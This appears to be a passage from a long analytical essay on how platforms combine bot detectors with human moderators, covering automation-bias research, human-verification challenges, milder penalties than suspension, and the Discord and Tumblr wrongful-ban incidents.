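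When the AI was wrong, 46% of people given a single suggestion still chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments. When the AI was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the arguments took longer, with a median of 236 seconds instead of 204.

That is a large improvement for half a minute's work, but the experiment provides little evidence about false accusations, the mistake that matters most in a bot queue. Sekwenz and colleagues dropped 39 participants, some for technical problems and some for reporting harmless posts. People who saw the arguments were also no more lenient. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of them chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of the other group.

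Good advice doesn't always help, either. In *ComplLLM* (2026), Guo, Hartline and colleagues had 232 people judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw the verdict of one demographic group of raters as a recommendation, and the right answer was the majority verdict of all raters. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with only the recommendation, and 48.2% when they also saw the prediction of a model trained on the task, even though that prediction was the most informative help offered. Accuracy was 60.9% when they instead saw a short list of cues not reflected in the recommendation. That is still poor, but it suggests that moderators need another verdict less than they need evidence the detector hasn't used.

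Advice can also change which people a moderator treats unfairly. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants. Without advice, participants favoured the more powerful side in several ways. Suggestions that they believed came from an AI reduced most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had written the suggestions from real moderators' answers, so even good advice had these side effects.

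### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. It outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

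One experiment in their collection shows the difference. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when the AI is wrong. Bot review is probably more like the hotel review task, since people without help are poor at recognising convincing bots.

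The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. This analysis left out simple classifiers, so it applies more to a language model that advises moderators than to a traditional bot detector. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

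These results don't justify removing the moderators, because many of the experiments measured accuracy, which usually counts every mistake equally. Suppose that a detector misses 10 of 100 bots and wrongly flags 10 of 100 people. A moderator reduces the number of wrongly flagged people to 2 but lets 30 bots through. Mistakes rise from 20 to 32, but if a wrongful suspension does 50 times as much harm as a missed bot, the total harm falls from 510 to 130.

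Experience gives reviewers some protection against a detector's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI's marks. On some scans, the marks were false positives, like the flag on Marta's account. These marks cut the share of those scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but didn't change the share for very experienced readers. However, each group contributed only 30 readings per condition.

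*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a less reassuring study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The 27 radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest. Moderators could likewise come to trust a detector that is nearly always right about crude spambots, and then follow it when it is wrong about Marta.

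*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks like their own, and among the nine that did, the bias was much weaker in those that also tested such experts. Many of the other participants were crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Professional moderators may therefore show less bias, unless their employer also rewards them for speed.

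### Time, quotas and fatigue

Reviewing the queue of 37,600 accounts would take 157 eight-hour shifts at two minutes per account, or 13 shifts at ten seconds, the pace implied by the estimate for Tuenti. A manager with 20 moderators and a new queue every day has an obvious reason to set a quota close to the faster pace. In ten seconds, a moderator can read the score, the username and perhaps three posts. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people stick more closely to an AI's suggestion when time is short.

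There is little direct evidence on quotas in bot review, but moderators elsewhere describe the same pressure. In *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021), moderators of voice-based forums reported that they often lacked the time to give useful items proper attention. Li and colleagues cite studies in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgment. Fatigue probably adds to this, because the crowd workers who judged Facebook and Renren profiles made more mistakes as they went on.

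Platforms also divide reviewers' time unevenly between languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated review using the staff numbers platforms had reported. In the simulation, review noticeably reduced exposure to hate speech for users of English, French and German, but left posts in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese practically unmoderated. If a platform staffed bot review the same way, a wrongly flagged Portuguese speaker would get a more hurried review or a longer wait than a German speaker.

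Even a little extra work affects what reviewers do. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant they had to supply the correct figure. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a moderator has to write a justification to clear an account but can confirm a flag with one click, the platform encourages her to agree with the detector. It should require a written reason for suspending an account, not for clearing one.

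### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green argues against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policy documents. He first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. Police in London, for example, judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also points out that governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

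His second claim is that oversight rules can themselves do harm, by making a flawed system seem safe to adopt and by shifting the blame to the person operating it. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed the investigators, despite having said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The same thing could happen with bot detection. Suppose a platform suspends accounts without human review and sets a cautious threshold, so that it wrongly suspends only 0.1% of people, or 980. Then it hires moderators to check every flag and, relying on them to catch mistakes, lowers the threshold until it wrongly flags 2% of people. If the score sways the moderators into confirming 40% of these flags, the platform suspends 7,840 people, eight times as many as it did without human review. Even if the moderators wrongly confirmed only 10% of these flags,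 it would suspend twice as many.

Some of the evidence counts against Green's first claim. Experts seem less prone to automation bias when the task is their own, and Green himself notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that much of the research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks disconnected from real practice. But this is as much a problem for people who think oversight works as for Green.

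Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second, and discusses what must be true of the reviewer for the safeguard to be real. Green would probably agree with much of this. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions, but he wants agencies to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee a particular algorithm before anyone relies on them to do it. He also accepts mostly automatic decisions where an algorithm is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion, which fits the removal of accounts that are a minute old.

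Green wrote about governments, and part of his argument doesn't apply well to bot detection. He worries that effective oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose, but few people consider it unjust to remove spambots. His arguments about false security and blame do apply fully. A moderator can be blamed for a wrongful suspension because she gave the final approval, even though she didn't choose the threshold, the quota or what appears on her screen.

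### What the moderator should see

The simplest remedy is to hide the score until the moderator has recorded her own judgment. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions, measures of this kind reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed in a study where 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent.

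People who judge first can still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of medical images gave their opinion before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

A platform can avoid this by never showing moderators the score. It can still combine the detector's probability with a moderator's verdict by multiplying the odds, as in the earlier calculations. If the score has influenced her verdict, that calculation counts the same evidence twice. Platforms that show the score should record the moderator's verdict before and after she sees it, as researchers do in the method *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes, because the difference measures how far she follows the detector.

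A moderator who can't see the detector's score still knows that the account was flagged. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about radiologists, who may unconsciously change their standards when software fills their list with likely cancers. Mixing unflagged accounts into the queue would make the moderator less sure whether the detector flagged a given account, but reviewing them would also take up her time.

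Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show people the AI's reasons. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in the 2026 analysis, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Lai and colleagues found that showing the words their model relied on most could make people's rules worse, because participants copied those words. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it. This may explain the mixed results.

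Some AI output is easy to check, such as citations to court files. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a tool supplied these citations to help people check whether debt cases met the legal requirements. If the tool cited a page for the debtor's address, the reviewer could open that page and look. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they needed over 25% less time.

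Reasons for a bot flag are often easy to check but don't settle whether the account is a bot. "The username ends in eight digits" and "200 reposts a day" are both true of Marta, and a moderator who confirms them may become more confident in a wrong flag. "Forty accounts posted this sentence within two seconds" is a much better reason. The screen should also show evidence against the flag, such as Marta's argument with her neighbour about a penalty.

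Moderators also need a way to answer "not enough evidence", which should leave the account active. They may rarely use it if they can see the detector's verdict. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice are less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for being right.

### Checking the moderators

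Many platforms could easily count how often moderators overrule the detector, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they are correcting its mistakes. In the example queue, a perfect moderator would clear 52% of the accounts. A moderator who errs 10% of the time would also clear 52%, because the bots she wrongly clears nearly offset the people she fails to clear. A moderator who cleared 52% at random would leave about 9,400 people suspended. The moderators who confirm 95% of bots and 40% of people would clear only 34%, which is a useful warning sign if the platform knows the detector's precision. The platform needs to know this because the right rate varies with precision, and a perfect moderator would clear at most 3% of the accounts flagged by a detector as precise as Facebook's DEC.

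Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is effectively automatic. That makes sense when the detector is poor, but it would be unfair to a moderator using a detector that is usually right. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between moderators can also overstate the quality of their decisions when they have all seen the same suggestion.

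The test accounts suggested earlier give a more direct measure. If a moderator reviews 240 accounts a day and 10 of them are planted accounts that belong to people, she will see 50 planted accounts in a five-day week. A moderator who errs 10% of the time would wrongly confirm about 5 of them as bots, and one who errs 40% of the time would wrongly confirm about 20. Five mistakes out of 50 are consistent with a true error rate from 3% to 22%, so a week is enough to notice a serious problem but not to rank colleagues. The planted accounts should be ones that the detector flagged and whose owners have since proved who they are.

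*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Nobody seems to have run a similar test in bot detection by adding accounts known to be human to the moderators' queue. Such a test would at least show whether hiding the detector's score helps. If moderators still confirm 40% of the human accounts as bots without seeing the score, the accounts are hard to judge, and the moderators need better evidence rather than protection from automation bias.

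The earlier calculation for two moderators assumed that their mistakes were independent, which is less likely if both see the score. If each wrongly confirms the flag for 40% of the 19,600 people and both must agree, they would suspend 3,136 people if their mistakes were independent. But suppose that 30% of the people have scores so high that any moderator who sees them confirms the flag, and that each moderator independently misjudges one in seven of the rest. Each moderator still has an error rate of 40%, but together they would suspend 6,160 people. The second moderator should therefore not see the score or the first moderator's verdict.

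### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can read an account's whole history in seconds and doesn't get tired, so it is an obvious candidate for the first review. But if it makes the same mistakes as the detector, its agreement adds little evidence.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten answers from the same model carried as much information as 1.07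 to 1.81 independent ones.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a language model shares a bot detector's mistakes. It compared language models with another kind of automated judge on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind to the other helped little. But both kinds worked from the same material, whereas many bot detectors don't rely on text. A language model that reads posts may be more independent of a detector that uses only login data.

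A platform can use accounts known to belong to people to test whether the model's mistakes overlap with the detector's. They overlap if, for example, the model calls 40% of the flagged accounts bots but only 10% of the unflagged ones. If it also recognises 95% of bots in both groups, a "bot" verdict multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by 9.5 among unflagged accounts, but by only 2.4 in the queue of flagged accounts, where the platform would use the model.

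Even that model could be useful if the platform allowed it to clear accounts but not to suspend them. It would remove 11,760 people and 900 bots from the queue of 37,600, cutting the moderators' work by a third. If moderators misjudged 10% of the 7,840 people still in the queue, they would wrongly suspend 784. The error rate would probably be higher, because the remaining people are the ones who look most like bots. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, a 2025 comparison of 1,854 adults and six reasoning models, suggests that moderation cases that are hard for the models tend to be hard for people too. At a 40% error rate, moderators would wrongly suspend 3,136 people.

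The language model could also summarise each account for the moderator, but the summary may leave out something she needs. A summary of Marta's account might list her reposts and omit the argument with her neighbour. A second language model is a poor safeguard against such omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes were especially bad at noticing omissions, and none of the five types of remedy it tested made them reliable. The moderator should be able to open the original posts from the summary, and she needs enough time to read some that it doesn't mention.

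## What can a platform do short of suspension?

When a moderator still can't tell after careful review whether an account is a bot, the platform can choose a response that hampers a bot but is easy to reverse if the account turns out to belong to a person. According to X's rules page *Authenticity* (2025), X may lock an account until the owner gives a phone number or solves a puzzle, keep the account's posts out of search results and recommendations, or temporarily withdraw a feature such as direct messages. X reserves immediate permanent suspension for severe violations.

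The table lists the main responses from mildest to harshest, and how each would affect Marta and someone who runs a bot that posts as much as she does.

| Response | What Marta loses | What the bot's operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account and score it again later | Nothing | Nothing |
| Limit how fast it can post | Most of her 200 reposts a day | Run more accounts |
| Limit who sees its posts | Readers, perhaps without knowing it | Notice the limit and switch accounts |
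| Label it as automated | Credibility | Find readers who don't mind the label |
| Pause one function, such as voting | That function | Use another account for it |
| Set a challenge | A minute and some privacy, or her access if she can't pass | Pay for software, a phone number or a person |
| Make it read-only | The ability to post and reply | Pass a challenge or replace the account |
| Suspend it for a week | All use of the account for a week | Wait, or replace the account |

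The order is only rough. The same challenge can take one person five seconds and shut another out completely.

### Slowing an account down

Platforms can keep watching doubtful accounts that have few followers, because a bot with few readers does little harm while the detector collects more data. The next step up is to limit how often an account can post. If the platform held doubtful accounts to 20 posts a day, Marta could still argue about the penalty, but an operator who wanted 10,000 posts a day would need 500 accounts instead of 50 accounts posting 200 times each.

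Speed limits work best against bots that earn money per action. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a critical commentary, gives a price of two cents for a bought upvote on Reddit. If an account costs a dollar to set up, its operator has to sell 50 votes to earn that back. This takes six hours at 200 votes a day. With a limit of ten a day it takes five days, by which time the detector may have caught the account.

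But a rate limit does little against small purchases of votes. According to the same commentary, twenty bought votes, which cost 40 cents, can lift a planted advertisement high enough for chatbots to start quoting it.

A platform can also withhold a single feature from some accounts. In January 2025, moderators complained that bot farms were using Reddit's option to hide posting history to conceal coordinated activity (PPC Land, 2026). One moderator suggested reserving the option for accounts at least a year old, to "Increase the $ cost of bot farming". Bot operators would then have to keep accounts for a year or buy old ones, and most newcomers would hardly miss the feature.

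### Limits that the user can't see

A platform can limit an account's reach without telling its owner. The extreme case is a shadowban, which lets someone keep posting but hides the posts from everyone else. Around 2021, Reddit accidentally sent its spam filter's internal notes to the phones of some moderators, including lyra, who describes them in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (2026). Moderators normally saw only that "Auto" had removed a comment. In lyra's example, the leaked note gave the comment a spam score of 0.73 and recorded that the account was less than two hours old, had negative karma (Reddit's measure of votes received) and had drawn four reports. It also listed the user's internet provider, email service and browser. A shadowban had hidden another comment from the same account, in which the user denied being somebody else and asked people to read the comment.

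The case for secrecy is that an operator who doesn't know about the limit will waste effort on a useless account instead of opening a new one. That probably works on careless spammers, but a professional can log out, look for his own posts and write a program that does the same for a thousand accounts. Marta has no reason to check, and may conclude that people no longer like her. She also can't appeal against a limit she doesn't know about, so the platform won't learn that it made a mistake.

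A hidden limit on an account is easier to defend for a few hours, while the platform gathers evidence, than for months. Even where the law allows longer hidden limits, they are likely to harm most the people who never suspect them.

### Reddit's name tags

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a policy under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Reddit would label permitted automation and ask only accounts that looked automated to prove that a person was behind them.

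Since 31 March, Reddit has put one of two labels on the profiles of automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). "Developer Platform App" is for programs built on Reddit's own tools, and "App" is for other automated accounts that developers have registered or Reddit has identified. Reddit also encouraged people to run their automation from a separate account. X's *Developer Agreement* requires developers to label automated accounts.

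A label works well for a useful bot, which can keep working while readers learn what it is, but less well for an account that is only suspected of being a bot. PPC Land describes a moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores but writes every comment by hand. Her account could receive the App label, and readers might then ignore what she wrote. X goes further with some locked accounts. Visitors may see a message that the account has shown unusual activity and have to confirm that they still want to view it. If Marta's neighbour saw that message on her profile, he could easily think X had found her guilty.

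The second part of Reddit's policy is verification, which Huffman said would be "rare" and wouldn't affect most users, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), reported that Reddit looks for signals such as how quickly an account writes or posts. Reddit doesn't object to people using AI to write their posts, though individual communities can.

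Huffman described three kinds of test. The lightest is a passkey, a login method in which the user usually touches a sensor or looks at a camera instead of typing a password. The next is a biometric service from another company, such as World ID, which is meant to show that each user is a different person without recording a name. The last is government ID, which Huffman called the "least preferred" option and would use only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia. Reddit began with passkeys and Face ID, the face recognition on Apple's phones.

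Accounts that fail the check may be "restricted", which could mean slower posting or something close to a ban. Users worried about false flags from the start. One said that Instagram had mistaken her account for an automated one and hadn't restored it after she sent videos of herself, and that she could find no way to reach a human. Others feared that people would report opponents as bots to force them through a check, since Reddit also plans to treat comments that call someone a bot as a signal that the account may be automated. PPC Land notes that Huffman's post gave no specific safeguards against such false reports.

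Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but that number doesn't measure the policy's effect, because Reddit was already removing accounts before the policy began. In July, Reddit said its updated AI systems were preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*), but that number doesn't measure it either. Nobody outside Reddit seems to know how many accounts it has challenged, how many passed, or how many of those that failed belonged to people.

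### What does passing a challenge prove?

Suppose the platform with a million accounts challenges all 37,600 that its detector flagged, and 95% of people and 30% of bots pass (these rates are invented). Of the 13,580 accounts that fail, 12,600 are bots and 980 belong to people. Suspending every flagged account could have affected 19,600 people, so the challenge removes 95% of the potential mistakes.

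Of the accounts that pass, 22% are bots. A pass is good evidence that Marta is human, but it shouldn't exempt her account from later checks.

If bots improve and 90% of them pass the test, only 1,800 bots fail, along with the same 980 people, so people make up more than a third of the failures. A platform that keeps using an old test could end up mainly punishing people who are bad at it, while believing it still catches bots.

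The oldest challenges are probably near that point. X may ask the owner of a locked account to enter a code sent by email or to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Entering the code proves only that a person or program can read the inbox. On Slashdot, one reader responded to Reddit's announcement with a list of headlines about software that beats CAPTCHAs, including one that gave a success rate of 100%. Another reader, a Linux user, complained of regularly failing Google's version despite selecting all the right pictures.

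Phone checks cost bot operators more because they need a phone number to receive each code, though they can rent one. In October 2023, X began testing "Not a Bot" in New Zealand and the Philippines, where new users had to verify a phone number and pay a dollar a year before they could post, like or reply. Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) think in *Social Media Bot Policies* that this might reduce large networks of bots, but are unsure about bots that people run individually. That seems right, since the fee is small for one convincing account but adds up to a million dollars a year for a million disposable ones.

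Newer tests check that a person is physically present. In October 2026, X introduced a liveness check for accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to its announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The user submits a selfie video or uses Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. X planned to add a test in which people wave at the camera, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026).

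Google was already testing its own hand check in July. James (2026) reports in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* that the check maps 21 points on the user's hand and that testers beat it with a stock photo. The product is experimental, and Google can fix that fault. A generated video of a waving hand would be a harder test of the idea.

Passkeys have a different weakness. When a user sets one up, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one and gives the other to the site. At login, the device signs a random message from the site and reports that somebody touched the sensor. The site can verify the signature but not the touch. A program that imitates a device can send the same report, unless the site requires a manufacturer's certificate showing that real hardware made the key. A commenter on Slashdot raised this objection to Reddit's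 plan, adding that passkeys were never designed to prove that a human is present. The objection is strong because some of the passkeys Reddit had in mind come from password managers, which are themselves software. In an interview reported in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman said that Face ID or Touch ID "proves there's a person there or gets you pretty far", and the weaker of those two claims is easier to defend because software can imitate the device.

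An operator can still pass a test that requires genuine hardware by hiring someone to touch the device. If each test takes ten seconds and the helper earns $5 an hour, a pass costs about 1.4 cents in wages. One helper can serve any number of accounts, because the platform can't tell from a passkey whether the same person is behind several of them. World ID is meant to prevent this by giving each person a single credential. The operator would then need a different person for every account, which is much more expensive, although people could still rent out their credentials.

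None of these tests shows who operates the account afterwards. Radivojevic and colleagues created accounts by hand on eight platforms, including X, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit. They completed the email checks, and the CAPTCHAs on the two platforms that required them, then used a script to log in and post AI-generated material. They watched the posts for about seven weeks in June and July 2024, and no platform stopped the bots. They estimated that someone could set up around a hundred such accounts in a few hours.

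The experiment shows that passing a human check at registration is weak evidence that a person is running the account a week later, because a bot's operator can pass the check. Challenges at unpredictable times while the bot is active are harder for an operator to handle, because someone has to be available for every account. The experiment doesn't show that the platforms would have missed an active spammer, since its bots were harmless and its Reddit bot posted only in a private forum.

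### People who can't take the test, or won't

In October 2026, a Japanese blogger who had used X only in a web browser since it was called Twitter found that he couldn't sign back in. Spiegel (2026), in *𝕏 に人間と認められなかったので活動を停止します* ("X didn't accept me as human, so I'm stopping"), writes that the site directed him to continue in its phone app. He didn't want the app on his phone, so he put it on a tablet, but gave up when it required biometric verification. He couldn't close the account either, because he had to sign in to do so.

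Spiegel declined the test rather than failing it, but X's systems may not be able to distinguish the two. This is one man's account, and he says he lost little. Someone who used X to find work would have had to accept the camera test or lose the income.

Others lack the software needed to pass a CAPTCHA. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human* that reCAPTCHA, Google's version of the CAPTCHA, now requires Android phones to have a recent version of Google Play Services. This is a serious problem for people who use GrapheneOS or another system with Google's software removed. They often care a lot about privacy, and few are likely to be bots.

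Platforms can offer an alternative to people who can't complete a test. Google's hand check, for example, falls back on pictures or sound. That helps people without a webcam or with a disability, but a bot operator can ask for the fallback too, so the check is only as hard to pass as its easiest version. Text messages involve a similar compromise. Dent (2026), in *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans*, presents Google's wider use of them since the November suspension as a way to prevent mistaken suspensions. A text message works on almost any phone, so it suits most users better than a face scan, though not someone whose number has changed. It is also one of the easier tests for a bot operator to pay to get past.

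Users may refuse verification for privacy reasons even when the equipment works. Huffman promised that no verification system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their Reddit activity to the verification company. Reddit's age checks in the UK already work partly this way. According to FIDO Alliance's *reddit implements mandatory id verification for uk users under online safety act*, the verification company Persona stores an ID or selfie for at most seven days and doesn't share it with Reddit, which keeps only the result and the user's date of birth. A bot check wouldn't need the date of birth. But users still have to trust both companies to keep their promises, and several told Reddit they would leave if it made ID compulsory.

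These losses are a good argument for testing only suspicious accounts, which Novaknown criticises Reddit for doing. With the invented pass rates, testing all million accounts would stop 14,000 bots instead of 12,600, but it would lock out 49,000 people instead of 980, or about 34 more people for each extra bot. The bots that escape a selective check may be unusually harmful, since a company can buy an old, respectable account to plant its advertisements. Randomly checking accounts that try to do something valuable to spammers, such as posting links to shops, would catch some of these bots and lock out far fewer people than testing everyone.

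### When an account fails

What happens after a failed test can matter more than the test. Take the earlier costs, with 50 for a wrongful suspension and 1 for a missed bot. Suppose that the test costs each person 0.1 in time and privacy, and let L be the loss to a person who fails it. With the same pass rates, the expected cost of challenging an account is

(1 − p) × (0.1 + 0.05 × L) + p × 0.3

If the platform suspends everyone who fails the challenge, L is 50, and a challenge is better than leaving the account alone only when the chance that it is a bot is above 79%. If the platform instead makes the account read-only until its owner finds another way to prove they are human, L might be 2. A challenge is then better than inaction above about 22%, provided that a read-only bot does no harm. At 50%, this challenge halves the expected harm, whereas review by a moderator who errs 10% of the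 time did more harm than inaction.

Read-only access is very useful to people but of little use to most bots. Marta could follow her club and save her old posts, though she couldn't answer her neighbour. On an email account, the platform can block sending but let messages arrive, so that the owner can still reset the password for her electricity account. A spammer gains almost nothing from an inbox he can't send from, but a thief who has hijacked the account gains a great deal, so the platform should rule out theft first.

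A week-long suspension does more damage. The translator who earns $2,000 a month through her account would lose up to about $460, while an operator with 500 accounts would keep using the other 499. The main advantage of a time limit is that a mistaken suspension ends even if nobody reads her appeal.

That advantage shrinks if the user doesn't know about the limit. On 3 September 2026, a wave of X users reported suspensions for breaking a rule against deceptive behaviour, and many seemed to be fans who use their accounts to swap merchandise. Funaki (2026), in *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）*, suspected an update to X's automatic spam detection, though X had announced nothing. Some users later said their suspensions had ended after a while. Someone halfway through a swap needs to know whether and when she will regain access, so the notice should give the end date.

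## How does a flag become a suspension that nobody decided on?

A mild response to a flag protects people only if the platform's software carries it out correctly. Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, meant to pause uploads from flagged accounts until staff reviewed them. For about two months in 2026, a bug banned some of those accounts instead, and the bans stayed in place even after staff found nothing wrong.

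### Discord, May to July 2026

The flags came from image matching, not bot detection. Discord compares uploaded pictures with a database of known child sexual abuse images. PhotoDNA, the standard tool for this, turns a picture grey, divides it into small blocks and gives each block a number. It then measures how far apart two pictures' numbers are. According to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, each company sets its own threshold for a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies of known images, but also more harmless pictures. Discord also uses a machine learning model to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet. In its statement on the bans, Discord didn't specify which method had produced the false matches.

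According to Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), staff were supposed to review anything other than an exact PhotoDNA match. Once Discord had confirmed that an image was illegal, it would permanently ban the user and report them to the US centre that passes such cases to the police.

The company explained the failure in a series of posts on X, which donn copied to the forum Tildes in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. The table compares the design with what happened.

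| Step | Design | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software matches an image | Uploads pause | The account is banned |
| Staff review the image | The owner can still use the account | The owner is locked out |
| Staff find it harmless | Uploads resume | The ban stays |

The bug affected around 8,200 accounts between May and early July, and 200 more over the weekend of 4 and 5 July. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that Discord permanently suspended one user for alleged child abuse material after they posted a screenshot from the game Minecraft. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, who attributed only the weekend's 200 bans to pictures of grids, such as chessboards and spreadsheets, and the rest to "other benign images". News reports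 often blamed grids for all the bans.

Several reports also got the reviewers' role wrong. According to Discord, staff reviewed the accounts and cleared them, but the bug then stopped the bans from lifting. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the flags as "bypassing human review", and LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* also describes a glitch that bypassed the human step. The reports are right that no reviewer approved the bans, because each ban came before the review. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) gives the correct order, in which the bug turned temporary upload restrictions into bans and then prevented the cleared accounts from being restored.

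By Discord's account, its staff checked the flags and reached the right answer, so requiring human review or doubling the number of reviewers would not have fixed the problem. Discord has an interest in saying that a person checks every flag, and nobody outside the company has seen its logs. But its account is somewhat more believable because it includes an embarrassing admission, that thousands of people stayed banned after staff had cleared them. Its claim to have unbanned everyone is more doubtful, since Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* mentions that a note added by X users disputed it.

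The lesson also applies to bot detection because the fault lay between the flag and the penalty, so the type of detector did not matter. If Discord had flagged Marta for reposting 200 times a day, the same bug would have banned her and kept her out after a moderator had read about the penalty. Discord also acts on behaviour, and its *Our Approach to Delivering a Positive User Experience* describes software that analyses server joins and other metadata so that the company can respond to patterns of abuse with challenges or bans.

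A bot flag is usually much less urgent than a flag on a picture that may show a child being abused, where stopping uploads before review is easy to defend. A suspected bot with 40 followers can keep its account until a moderator has reviewed it.

### Tumblr, March 2026

One afternoon in March 2026, an automated system banned dozens of accounts on the blogging site Tumblr. Some users received an email that attributed the ban to "an internally-generated report" and added that "Automated means may have been used", according to The Verge's *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked*. Users couldn't tell from this wording what they had done wrong, or whether a person had made that judgment.

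Chenda Ngak, a spokeswoman for Tumblr's owner, Automattic, told The Verge that the system had flagged users incorrectly. The company had restored their accounts and disabled the system while improving it. Ngak said fewer than 200 accounts were affected. Tumblr's *Digital Services Act* page describes both automated processes and human moderation, but Ngak didn't mention a human reviewer in her statement.

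Switching the whole system off was a reasonable response at Tumblr, where the flags were the problem. It would have been a bad response at Discord, because people could then have shared known abuse images unnoticed. Discord expected false matches and had staff to catch them, so it needed a way to turn off the automatic ban while the detector kept sending flags to reviewers. A platform that can only turn off both together has to choose between wrongful suspensions and no detection.

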